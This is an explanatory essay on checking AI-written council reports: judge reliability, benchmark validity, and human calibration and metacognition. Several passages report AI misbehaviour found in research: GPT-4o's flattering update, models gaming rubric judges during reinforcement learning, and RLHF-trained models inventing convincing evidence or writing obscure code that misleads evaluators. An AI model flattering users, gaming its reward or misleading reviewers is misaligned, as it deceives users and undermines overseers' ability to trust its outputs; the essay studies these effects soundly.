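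The small judge that Bagaria and colleagues tested on altered replies also did poorly. But both studies counted verdicts, and a judge can lower its score without changing its verdict, so the officers should look at the scores themselves.

The same tests work on human raters. Each rater should see only one version of the report, since anyone who reads both will spot the difference. The officers would need several raters per version, because a gap between two raters' scores might only mean that one is stricter. A planted error may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. Still, if accuracy ratings don't fall after someone corrupts the winter range, the officers have good reason not to rely on those ratings.

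### Consistency is not enough

An unreliable score can't closely track the quality it is meant to measure. A measure with a reliability of 0.4 can't correlate more than about 0.63, the square root of 0.4, with even a perfect measure of the same quality. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with 26 years of experience whose official effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely changes that much in a year, so the score could hardly have been valid.

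High reliability only raises the limit on how well a score can measure quality. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated calls to a model judge made its scores more stable but no more accurate. On the Portuguese essays, the judges had similar correlations with human scores, all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Whether a student passed could therefore depend on the judge. Newer versions of the same models also shifted scores by up to 133 points, which could make a group of students seem to improve or decline when their writing hadn't changed.

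Shared mistakes can even raise some measures of reliability. *Cronbach's alpha*, a common one, rises when a judge's verdicts on different items are correlated. If a judge passes confident reports and fails hesitant ones on every criterion, its mistakes occur together and alpha is high. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) therefore recommends using trusted labels to report, for each criterion, how often a judge wrongly accepts and how often it wrongly rejects.

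### Labels that come from a judge

If those labels come from another model judge, the benchmark is circular, because a high score shows only that the judge being tested agrees with the model that made the labels.

Suppose a benchmark uses a model's labels for which report is better in each of 100 pairs, and 80 of those labels are right. Judge X makes the same choices as the model, so it scores 100% on the benchmark but is right on only 80 pairs. Judge Y is right on those 80 pairs and on 15 of the 20 that the model got wrong, so it is right on 95 pairs but scores only 85%. The benchmark ranks X above Y, even though Y is more accurate, and collecting more labels from the same model would only make that ranking look more certain.

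Human labels avoid this circularity, but they can have other faults. Chen, Chen and colleagues tried to predict the labels in five public test sets from surface features alone, ignoring the quality of the content. They matched 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known set of chatbot comparisons. RewardBench, another well-known set, had a rule that the better answer must not be longer. This created a new shortcut, and choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. A judge can therefore score fairly well on such sets by responding to style. The officers can test their own labels by checking how often the longer report is the one labelled better.

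If the council can't afford to have people label everything, a model can propose labels, and people can check them by labeling a random sample without seeing the proposals. The proposing model should come from a different family than the judges under test. This makes it less likely that the proposed labels and the judges share mistakes, but models from different companies can still make the same ones.

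### Predicting what happens next

Predictive evidence comes from comparing a score with something the score didn't include. For the bus reports, the officers could wait for the grid operator's quotation and a winter trial, then see whether reports with high accuracy scores came closer to the real figures. They could also count the corrections councillors asked for. If the high-scoring reports did no better in a sample of a few dozen, the score would have little practical value.

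The outcome used to test a score needs to be chosen as carefully as the score itself. Jacobs and Wallach discuss models that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The models predicted future medical costs, assuming that patients with the greatest needs cost the most. But Black patients often had less access to care, so they cost less than white patients with the same needs. In one model that researchers examined, Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differed in health, and only 18% of the patients it picked were Black. A model can predict costs well and still miss the people who most need help. Similarly, whether the council adopted a report would be a poor test of the report's accuracy if councillors tend to adopt confident reports.

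Evidence about later outcomes is scarce for AI benchmarks, so people often have to infer what a high score means from the tasks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, examines the tasks in three tests of professional work: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, which sets tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The tasks take people an average of 7 hours in GDPval, 29 hours in the Remote Labor Index and 2 hours in APEX-Agents.

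| Conclusion from a high score | How well the score supports it |
|---|---|
| The system can complete separate tasks when the instructions are clear | Well, because the benchmarks consist of such tasks |
| The system will be more useful to professionals | Fairly well, because the tasks resemble parts of real jobs |
| The system can replace a professional | Poorly, because the tasks leave out much of the job |

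They leave out interaction and context. The AI gets one set of instructions and hands in one set of files. It can't ask the client what they meant or respond to comments, and it doesn't have to work within a company's policies and strategy. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the material the task needs. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files on purpose, which probably makes it more realistic.

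A high GDPval score is therefore good evidence that an AI system could draft a bus report from a clear brief, but much weaker evidence that it would ask whether the council still plans to sell the depot. Brand and Burnham expect systems with high scores to change how professionals work, so that they spend more time delegating and checking. This is a reasonable reading of the tasks, but the review doesn't compare scores with later effects on jobs. In Epoch's more recent trial on its own work, none of six strong models met its standard for an employee, which is consistent with this reading.

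Scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable. In February 2026, the best results were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's score is the share of comparisons that the AI won or tied, while APEX-Agents uses a model to check outputs against rubrics. The Remote Labor Index mostly requires visual work, such as animation and 3D modeling, which AI was weak at.

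Low scores can also mislead if the test conditions hold a model back. The first runs on the Remote Labor Index gave AI systems one hour in total and little of the relevant software, so the scores probably understated what the models could do. The organisers then allowed far more time and installed more tools, but the next model they tested still scored only 4%. Lack of time and tools is therefore a less likely explanation for the low scores of that period. Scores have since risen well above 4%.

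### When the score becomes a target

Consequential evidence concerns what happens once people use a score. Jacobs and Wallach report that when American school districts used effectiveness scores to decide which teachers to keep, some schools manipulated the scores and teachers narrowed their lessons to what the tests covered. An informative score can therefore stop being informative once jobs depend on it.

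AI training puts far more pressure on a score. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The model therefore learns to produce whatever the scoring system rewards, including answers it rates too highly by mistake.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse, but OpenAI's account doesn't show by how much.

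The GPT‑4o update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the positive results from users. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

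OpenAI could have spotted the problem from two of the five kinds of evidence. The tests lacked content evidence because they didn't cover a fault that OpenAI's own guidelines discourage. Convergent evidence was available but unfavorable, since the experts and the user ratings disagreed. OpenAI now says it will block a release over such concerns even when the numbers look good.

Rubric scores can also mislead. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions, with a model judge scoring their answers against rubrics. A panel of three stronger judges checked the results. With a weak training judge on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that judge newly credited early in training and 65% later on. With a better training judge, the figure stayed between 15%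 and 21%.

The weak judge made mistakes that a hurried person might make. It gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated a hint as an explicit statement, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The better judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but far fewer of them.

A better judge didn't solve the whole problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubrics, it preferred the model trained with the better judge on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubrics the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. Training made the answers almost three times as long. On a scale from 1 to 7, it raised completeness from 4.56 to 5.63 but lowered factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00 and concision from 5.71 to 2.80. About 90% of the points in the rubrics rewarded an answer for including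 something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults.

In the comparison without the rubric, the instructions told the judges to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors, which may have made the reversal larger. The panel consisted entirely of AI models. Its verdicts on single criteria matched those of medical and science experts about as well as experts match one another, but Mahmoud and colleagues report no such check for the overall preferences. Having human experts compare the answers would provide stronger evidence.

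Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern by having two judges score a model throughout its training. On hard medical questions, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 of the 600 steps and then declined. If the training judge had only been lenient by a fixed amount, both scores would have moved in the same direction. The widening gap suggests that the model was learning to produce answers that the training judge in particular scored highly.

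Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model can't rely on any one shortcut. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 3 points on the medical questions and 7 on the science ones, depending on the size of the model being trained. It slowed the decline but didn't stop it, as the largest model's science scores still fell by 16 to 18 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy. Stopping training at the peak would have avoided the loss, but the training judge's score kept rising, so it couldn't be used to tell when to stop.

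*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge to study which ones models exploit during training, and how. This resembles an alteration test, except that the researchers alter the judge instead of the text.

The officers would face a milder version of the problem if they gave an AI system their rubric and asked it to revise Report B until it got full marks. The report might gain a sentence for every criterion and become harder to read. The officers could withhold a few criteria from the AI and ask a councillor who hasn't seen the rubric to compare the old and new drafts. If the rubric score rises but the councillor prefers the old draft, the officers should find out why before revising more reports this way.

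## What makes people over- or underconfident in their evaluations

Most of these checks end with a person's judgment, such as an engineer deciding that the winter range is wrong or a councillor deciding that one draft is better than another. How far the council should rely on that judgment depends partly on whether the person knows when to doubt it.

Confidence in a report is different from confidence in one's own evaluation of it. An engineer who has found the range error may be 95% sure that Report A is unreliable. The engineer then has low confidence in the report but high confidence in the evaluation, and should get the figure corrected. A new councillor may also distrust Report A but have no idea how to tell whether the range is right, and so should ask an engineer.

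### Two raters with the same accuracy

Suppose the finance officer and the transport manager each check the same 20 claims from old bus reports. They decide whether the cited source fully supports, partly supports or doesn't support each claim, and say how likely each verdict is to be right. The council already knows the correct verdicts.

| | Finance officer | Transport manager |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 14 of 20 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
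| Average confidence when right | 85% | 79% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 85% | 49% |
| Average confidence overall | 85% | 70% |

The finance officer is 85% confident in every verdict, which is 15 points too high. The officer's confidence also has no resolution, because it is the same for right and wrong verdicts. The transport manager is well calibrated overall and has good resolution.

Resolution is useful when the council can recheck only some of the claims. The manager was 85% sure of 13 verdicts, of which 12 were right, and 42% sure of the other seven, of which only two were right. Rechecking those seven would catch five of the manager's six mistakes. The finance officer's confidence doesn't help the council choose which verdicts to recheck, and rechecking seven at random would catch about two mistakes.

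The manager was well calibrated overall, but not at each level of confidence. The manager was right 92% of the time when 85% sure, and 29% of the time when 42% sure. *Expected calibration error* averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level, weighted by the number of verdicts. It is about 9 percentage points for the manager and 15 for the finance officer.

A common measure of resolution is the *area under the type 2 ROC curve*, where "type 2" refers to people's judgements of their own judgements. The area is the chance that a rater was more confident in a randomly chosen right verdict than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and the finance officer scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. The manager's verdicts make 84 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. The manager was more confident in the right verdict in 60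 pairs and equally confident in both in 22, so the area is (60 + 11) ÷ 84, or 0.85.

Twenty verdicts are too few to be sure of any of this. Someone who is right 85% of the time in the long run would still get 14 or fewer out of 20 right about 7% of the time. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures of how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. With 50 judgements per person, scores from the odd-numbered and even-numbered items correlated at only 0.42 on average. With 100 judgements, the average was 0.86. Rahnev recommends at least 100 judgements per person, and 400 for studies of how people differ.

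The area also rises steeply when the task gets easier, and somewhat when people are generally more confident. If the manager had checked a report with glaring errors and the finance officer one with subtle errors, the manager could have scored higher for that reason alone. Rahnev's data came from simple visual tasks, such as deciding whether a grid contains more Xs or Os, so the numbers may differ for claims in reports. Checking 400 claims at two minutes each would take an officer more than 13 hours. A council can realistically find out whether its officers are overconfident as a group, but it will struggle to rank them by resolution.

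### Easy reading and falling standards

People can't observe the quality of their own judgement directly, so they rely on cues, some of which mislead them. *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?* describes how people often treat effort as a sign that they know little. They tend to be less confident in answers that took them longer, and students often expect to learn less from demanding study methods that actually work better.

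Ease can mislead in the opposite direction. Tankelevitch and colleagues point to research showing that people give less further thought to information they take in easily, or with high *processing fluency*. A smooth paragraph about the winter range may therefore seem true and escape a check that a clumsy one would have prompted. AI systems write smoothly whether or not they are right, so smoothness is probably a poor guide to their accuracy. Making text harder to read isn't a dependable remedy. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a study in which a hard-to-read font improved people's reasoning, but larger attempts to repeat that result have found no benefit.

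Effort also changes how much certainty people demand. Older theories assumed that people work on a question until they reach a level of confidence they set at the start. *Metacognitive Effort Regulation across Cultures* points out that this doesn't explain why people who think for a long time tend to end up with low confidence. According to Ackerman's *diminishing criterion model*, this happens because people lower their standard over time. The finance officer might want to be 90% sure before approving a claim, settle for 75% after five minutes without a clear answer, and accept 60% after ten.

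The model also includes a time limit, after which people stop even if they are still unsure. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, added a rule for giving up, based on a separate level of confidence. Three experiments with 596 people tested the new model on problem-solving and general knowledge questions.

An officer whose standard has fallen enough to accept a claim at 60% confidence isn't overconfident if they report the 60%. But if they only write "checked" beside the claim, councillors can't tell it from one the officer was 90% sure of. Recording confidence with each verdict lets councillors see the difference and shows where a second check would help most.

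These findings come from tasks other than judging AI reports. *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving* probably comes closest, because it tested the diminishing criterion model on real web searches as well as on problems. The model describes time spent on one question, so it doesn't predict that standards fall over the course of a report, although tiredness might lower them. If both mechanisms apply to reports, an officer could be overconfident about a false claim that reads well and underconfident about a correct verdict that took twenty minutes of arithmetic.

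### Longer explanations

The evidence on length comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), in which 301 people read AI answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. These estimates measure confidence in the output. Each person judged 40 answers, either to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects or to trivia questions.

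Among the 122 participants who saw the AI's usual explanations, confidence in its answers barely separated the right ones from the wrong ones, with an area under the curve of 0.59 or 0.60. The models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they gave to possible answers, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations didn't convey it.

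The other 179 people saw explanations in nine styles, which combined three lengths with three levels of expressed certainty. The long explanations typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest had about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The answer to each question was the same in every style.

In one experiment, people were more confident when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve, which measures that ability, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest, and the statistical test favoured no real difference. People and some model judges also tend to prefer longer outputs, but those results concern preference, not confidence.

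People also overestimated how often the AI was right on the multiple-choice questions. This result is less certain, because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from the whole range of model confidence, and the AI answered only 50% to 55% of these correctly. Participants who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The comparison of lengths doesn't have this problem, because each question appeared about equally often in every style.

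Like length, the wording of an explanation affected people's confidence, which was lower when the explanation began "I am not sure". When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both calibration and resolution improved. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most of them knew little about the subjects, so they could recognise that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one.

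Asking an AI how sure it is doesn't fully solve the problem. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well than its internal probabilities do. They also suggest that long answers that express no doubt may be especially persuasive to people without expertise. The models in the experiments are now old, and a 100-word explanation is far shorter than a report, so an engineer reading 3,000 words from a current system might react differently.

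### Missing what the AI left out

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) studied a more open-ended task, in which people wrote plans for four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before and after each plan, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7. Everyone received the same AI advice, from which the researchers had secretly removed important steps.

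In Study 1, 200 people could ask for advice, and they asked for it for 81% of the events. The researchers had removed one step from each piece of advice. In Study 2, the researchers removed three steps and randomly chose which of 300 people would get advice for two of their events.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: plans that included the removed step | 30% | 15% |
| Study 2: share of removed steps that people included | 25% | 18% |
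| Study 1: completeness compared with a model plan | 27% | 55% |
| Study 2: completeness compared with a model plan | 44% | 56% |

Advice made the plans more complete overall, but people who had it were more likely to miss steps the advice left out. In Study 1, the people who asked for advice may simply have been less careful. Study 2 rules out that explanation because it assigned advice at random. An AI model scored the plans, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

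A councillor reading Report B could overlook the missing grid connection in the same way, which is another reason for the officers to list their topics before opening either report.

Getting advice also raised people's confidence in the AI, even though the advice had gaps. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that the advice raised people's confidence in themselves too, but the evidence is weak. In Study 2, average self-confidence after the task was almost identical with and without advice. Their conclusion rests on a small difference in how closely people's ratings after the task followed their earlier ones.

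The studies differed on whether confident people did better work. Among those who asked for advice in Study 1, people with more confidence in their own planning wrote slightly less complete plans, possibly because they borrowed less of the AI's detailed text. In Study 2, people with more self-confidence wrote slightly more complete plans, and advice didn't measurably change this relationship. Study 2 provides better evidence about the effects of advice because people didn't choose whether to receive it.

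Neither study asked people how well they could evaluate the AI's advice. Someone who is good at planning a camping trip can still be bad at spotting what is missing from another person's plan.

### Training that made wrong answers convincing

A model trained on people's ratings might learn to seem right instead of being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model using a scoring system that stands in for human raters.

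One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. The other model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test each one. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with two different reward systems:

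| | Wrong verdicts before training | Wrong verdicts after training | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on similar judgements | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy hardly changed. In the first row, evaluators did worse after the models' training than they would have by tossing a coin, and they accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence. For programs, the increase was mainly in wrong verdicts given with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues warn against reading these confidence figures as true probabilities, because their payments discouraged evaluators from choosing 50%.

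Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the models were trained, and their average time on the programs rose slightly, from 540 seconds to 558. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators tried.

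Later work has cast doubt on whether ordinary training would do this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions couldn't be answered. The system that scored the answers wasn't given the passages, so it could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. When they gave the full text to both the answering system and the scoring system, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy after training was 72%, compared with about 50% in the original study.

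In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team say that cutting text is common in training, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the scoring system because real evaluators have no time to check long documents. The critics make the stronger case about training, since a developer would normally want to fix both problems. But they reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study, so the evaluators' mistakes remain good evidence that people can try just as hard and still accept more wrong answers when a model has learned to sound plausible.

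*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its responses got the top satisfaction rating, but it also made more unverified claims and more often used true statements to mislead. The experiment did not test whether evaluators could tell which claims were false.

### Feedback on known errors

When the correct answers are known, the standard way to improve poor calibration is to test people and show them the results. An organiser plants errors in a text, or has experts mark a sample, then compares each rater's verdicts and confidence with those answers. Steyvers and Peters report that training can improve people's calibration and resolution, and that feedback, reflection and attention to specific biases can reduce miscalibration. They caution that the way people receive feedback can change how they adjust their confidence.

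Much of this evidence comes from tasks without AI. Yi, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning*, reviewed 60 studies and found that only one measured how accurately learners judged their own performance. It is reasonable to expect feedback on planted errors to help people who check long AI reports, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

The kind of feedback probably matters. If the finance officer learns only that 14 of 20 verdicts were correct, the easiest response is to report 70% confidence every time. This would fix the officer's calibration but leave resolution at zero. To improve resolution, the officer needs to see which verdicts were wrong and what they had in common. Perhaps most of them involved energy units, or claims whose evidence was deep in a long document.

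The share of planted errors matters too. Suppose an officer catches 60% of false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones:

| | Practice text: 50 of 100 claims false | Real report: 10 of 100 claims false |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted claims that are true | 45 of 65 (69%) | 81 of 85 (95%) |
| Rejected claims that are false | 30 of 35 (86%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |

An officer who learned from the practice text to be 69% sure when accepting a claim and 86% sure when rejecting one would be 26 points underconfident about acceptances and 46 points overconfident about rejections on the real report. The organisers should therefore plant errors at about the rate they expect in real reports, even though a realistic practice set will need more claims. If they use a higher rate, they should at least tell the officers how much rarer errors will be in real reports.

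Real reports marked by experts contain natural errors at their natural rate, but experts who miss as much as Huang and colleagues' specialists did could pass their mistakes on to raters. Each mark should come with its evidence so that a second person can check it. Planted errors don't depend on experts finding them, but raters may learn to spot the organiser's habits, such as always raising a figure by a third. Varying the errors helps, as does deleting a few important passages, since the event-planning studies suggest that people easily overlook omissions.

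Asking people how confident they are can change how they judge. In two experiments, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that giving confidence ratings made people's decisions slower and more accurate (*Confidence ratings increase response thresholds in decision making*). The added accuracy would be welcome in a council, but it could be mistaken for an effect of feedback. To test whether feedback itself helps, the organisers need a comparison group that gives confidence ratings without learning the answers.

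The practice material should also resemble the real work. Tankelevitch and colleagues note that psychologists still disagree about whether skill in judging one's own thinking carries over from one subject to another. Practice on bus reports may do little to help an officer who next checks a report on housing. Even with bus reports, an officer who becomes well calibrated on single claims may still be badly calibrated about which report is better, because that judgement has no answer key.

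## Using people's own ratings to calibrate their confidence

An officer who thinks Report B is better has no answer key to show how often such judgements are right. Katyal and Fleming (2024) discuss several judgements with the same problem in *The future of metacognition research*, including choices based on personal value, judgements of beauty and reports of one's own feelings. A person can be more certain of feeling sad on one day than on another, but no outside measurement settles whether the person is sad.

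Katyal and Fleming suggest that when there is no ground truth, researchers could judge the accuracy of people's confidence by whether it is consistent with their own valuations. An officer who is sure that Report B is better should give it the higher score and choose it again two weeks later. These checks should fail more often when the officer is unsure.

Asking officers how good they are at judging reports would be simpler, but an officer with poor judgement and little insight into it might claim to be excellent. Katyal and Fleming point out that questionnaires of this kind rely on the self-knowledge they are meant to measure.

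Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a study in which chess players' reliance on an AI's advice depended on their confidence in themselves, while their confidence in the AI made no significant difference.

### Confident choices between snacks

The main experiment behind the proposal comes from *Confidence in value-based choice* (De Martino, Fleming and colleagues, 2013). People who had fasted for four hours lay in a brain scanner and chose one snack from each pair they were shown. After each choice, they moved a slider to show how confident they were that it was the right one for them. Each person made 340 choices, because the experiment used 170 pairs drawn from 19 snacks and showed each pair twice, with the sides swapped.

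Afterwards, people bid between £0 and £3 for each snack. They had a reason to bid honestly, because one of their choices led to a real auction and they then spent an hour in the laboratory with nothing else to eat.

Someone who bids £2 for a chocolate bar and 50p for a bag of sweets should choose the chocolate bar. People's choices usually followed their bids, and did so more closely when they were confident. Including confidence improved predictions of what people would choose for 19 of the 20 people in the analysis. The gap between the bids explained only 18% of the variation in confidence, so easy pairs don't fully explain this improvement.

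People reversed 14.7% of their choices when they saw the same pair again. On a scale from 0 to 500, their initial confidence averaged 211 for choices they later reversed and 340 for choices they repeated. Low confidence still predicted a reversal after the researchers controlled for the difference between the bids.

The 20 people were a selected group. De Martino and colleagues recruited 28 but excluded three whose choices were too erratic to analyse, four who moved too much in the scanner and one who used too narrow a range of confidence ratings. The finance officer, who was 85% confident in every verdict, would have been excluded for that last reason too.

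Another weakness is that the bids came after the choices. *Endogenous Formation of Preferences* (Voigt, Murawski and Bode, 2017) found that choosing between equally valued snacks changes what people will pay for them. Choosing may therefore have changed some bids to match the choices.

*Considering What We Know and What We Don't Know* (2025) avoids this problem because its participants rated the items first. Their later choices matched those ratings more closely when they were more confident about the values of both items.

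In *Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions*, Folke, Jacobsen and colleagues (2017) also found that people were more likely to change their minds about a choice if they had been less confident in it. The effect was strongest in people whose confidence reports were most accurate. Eye movements also reflected people's uncertainty, but didn't directly affect whether they changed their minds. This is one reason to ask officers how confident they are instead of inferring it from how they read.

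Folke and colleagues' second measure of consistency was whether people's choices contradicted each other. Someone who prefers snack A to B, and B to C, should also prefer A to C. People broke this rule less often in choices they were confident about. This check doesn't require repeating a choice, so the officers could do it in a single sitting. Seven reports on the same question make 21 pairs to compare and 35 groups of three to check for contradictions.

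### Whether people know their own priorities

People can also be inconsistent in a less visible way, by saying one quality matters most but choosing based on another. This affects rubrics because the officers set the weights by saying what they care about. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) developed a test for this inconsistency, the Knowledge of Weights method, in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*.

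People first make a series of choices between three options that differ in six respects. They then estimate how much weight they gave each respect in those choices, not how important they consider it in general, using percentages that add up to 100. Researchers use a statistical model to estimate the weights from the choices themselves, and compare the two sets of weights.

The model works out how much a person values each level of each attribute, such as a 10-minute or a 40-minute commute. It then uses the gap between the most and least valued levels:

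- weight of an attribute = its gap ÷ the total of the gaps for all attributes

Suppose an officer chooses between imaginary reports that differ in accuracy, coverage and clarity, and the gaps are 4, 5 and 1. Dividing each gap by their total gives weights of 40%, 50% and 10%. If the officer claims to have used 60%, 30% and 10%, coverage influenced the choices much more than the officer believes. The weights also depend on the reports being compared, because a quality that barely varies between them gets a small weight even from someone who cares about it a lot.

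In Study 1, 239 people took the test twice, 24 to 48 hours apart. Each time, they made 14 choices between imaginary homes that differed in commute, size, mortgage cost, school quality, attractiveness and plot size.

| | Choices predicted in the same session | Choices predicted in the other session | Correlation between the two sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights people stated | 82–83% | 81–82% | 0.76 |
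| Weights estimated from choices | 93% | 83–84% | 0.47 |

Guessing would predict a third of the choices correctly. The 93% overstates the model's accuracy because its weights were estimated from those same choices. The estimated weights predicted choices in the other session only about two percentage points more accurately than the weights people stated. People therefore knew their priorities well enough to describe them usefully.

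The weights people stated were also more stable between sessions (a correlation of 0.76) than the weights estimated from their choices (0.47). Cash and Oppenheimer calculated that the second correlation would have been about 0.75 if people had applied their first-day preferences perfectly on the second day, so much of the shortfall came from inconsistent choices. An officer who says every month that accuracy deserves half the weight may therefore still choose reports inconsistently.

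Stated and estimated weights had an average correlation of 0.54 in the first session and 0.53 in the second. Repeating the test without feedback didn't improve officers' knowledge of their own priorities. The test is also too imprecise to rank officers reliably, because their scores for how well the two sets of weights matched correlated at only 0.59 between sessions.

In Study 2, 825 people each made choices about one of four subjects: jobs, homes, romantic partners or colleges. The average correlation between their stated weights and the weights estimated from their choices was about 0.5 for every subject. Even simulated people who followed their stated weights exactly reached only 0.59 to 0.65, because 14 choices don't allow a precise estimate.

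Another measure showed more room for improvement, with the two sets of weights predicting different choices 14% to 17% of the time for real people, compared with 6% to 7% for simulated people. People's average confidence in their stated weights was around 80 out of 100 for all four subjects.

Study 3 tested whether knowing one's priorities leads to more satisfying choices. The 220 participants chose between descriptions of pop songs that listed features such as tempo, length and decade. The last three descriptions were of real songs, which participants then listened to and rated for enjoyment from 0 to 100.

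Among people without tied favourites, 40% had chosen the song they went on to enjoy most, compared with about 33% expected from guessing. They didn't know their priorities significantly better than the people who chose a different song. Within that second group, people who knew their priorities less well gave up more enjoyment, but the correlation was only 0.22. Cash and Oppenheimer hadn't planned to analyse this group separately, although the correlation was still 0.19 when they included everyone. They reasonably call the evidence suggestive.

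The songs also show that choosing from a description has limits. An officer who knows exactly how much coverage matters could still pick the wrong report when choosing between two by their summaries, if one summary exaggerates what its report covers.

The method assumes that people trade qualities off against one another. An officer who rejects any report with a dangerous error applies a minimum threshold, which percentages describe badly. The model also pulls each person's weights towards the group average, so it would understate how much that officer cares about accuracy.

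### A procedure for AI reports

These experiments used snacks, homes and songs, and none of them tested whether the method works for AI outputs. Tankelevitch and colleagues suggested using self-consistency for AI outputs in 2024 but left the testing to others. Colombatto and colleagues later measured people's self-confidence when they used generative AI, but they asked about planning an event and didn't have anyone judge the same advice twice. The following procedure is therefore an extrapolation:

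1. Choose at least 20 pairs of AI reports. Both reports in a pair should answer the same question, and some pairs should be close in quality. Remove the names of the AI systems.
2. Have the officer score each report out of 10, choose the better one in each pair and say how likely they are to make the same choice again.
3. Ask separately how likely each choice is to be right. People can be sure of their taste and still doubt their facts.
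4. Ask what percentage weight the officer gave to accuracy, coverage and clarity.
5. Two weeks later, show the same pairs again, mixed with new ones. Change the labels and the order, and don't let the officer see any notes or earlier scores.
6. For each level of confidence, work out how many choices the officer repeated. Check too whether the choices matched the scores.
7. Compare some of the confident choices with outside evidence, such as a claim check or an expert's verdict.

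Close pairs matter because nearly everyone will repeat a choice between an excellent report and a terrible one. Katyal and Fleming also describe research in which people were less confident about middling ratings than about very high or very low ones. If an officer's confident choices all involve extreme scores, a high repeat rate is weak evidence of how the officer judges ordinary reports.

Reading 40 reports of 3,000 words would take about eight hours per round. It is more practical to start with reports of around 500 words, since 40 of them would take less than an hour and a half. The results may not fully apply to longer reports, which have more room for contradictions and make it easier to lose track of the argument.

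Suppose the transport manager follows this procedure with 20 pairs:

| Manager's confidence of making the same choice again | Choices | Repeated two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 11 (92%) |
| 60% | 8 | 5 (63%) |

The manager predicted these repeats well. The *area under the type 2 ROC curve* can also measure resolution, with "repeated" and "reversed" in place of "right" and "wrong". Pairing each of the 16 repeated choices with each of the four reversed ones gives 64 pairs. The manager was more confident in the repeated choice in 33 pairs and equally confident in both choices in 26. Ties count as half, so the area is (33 + 13) ÷ 64, or 0.72.

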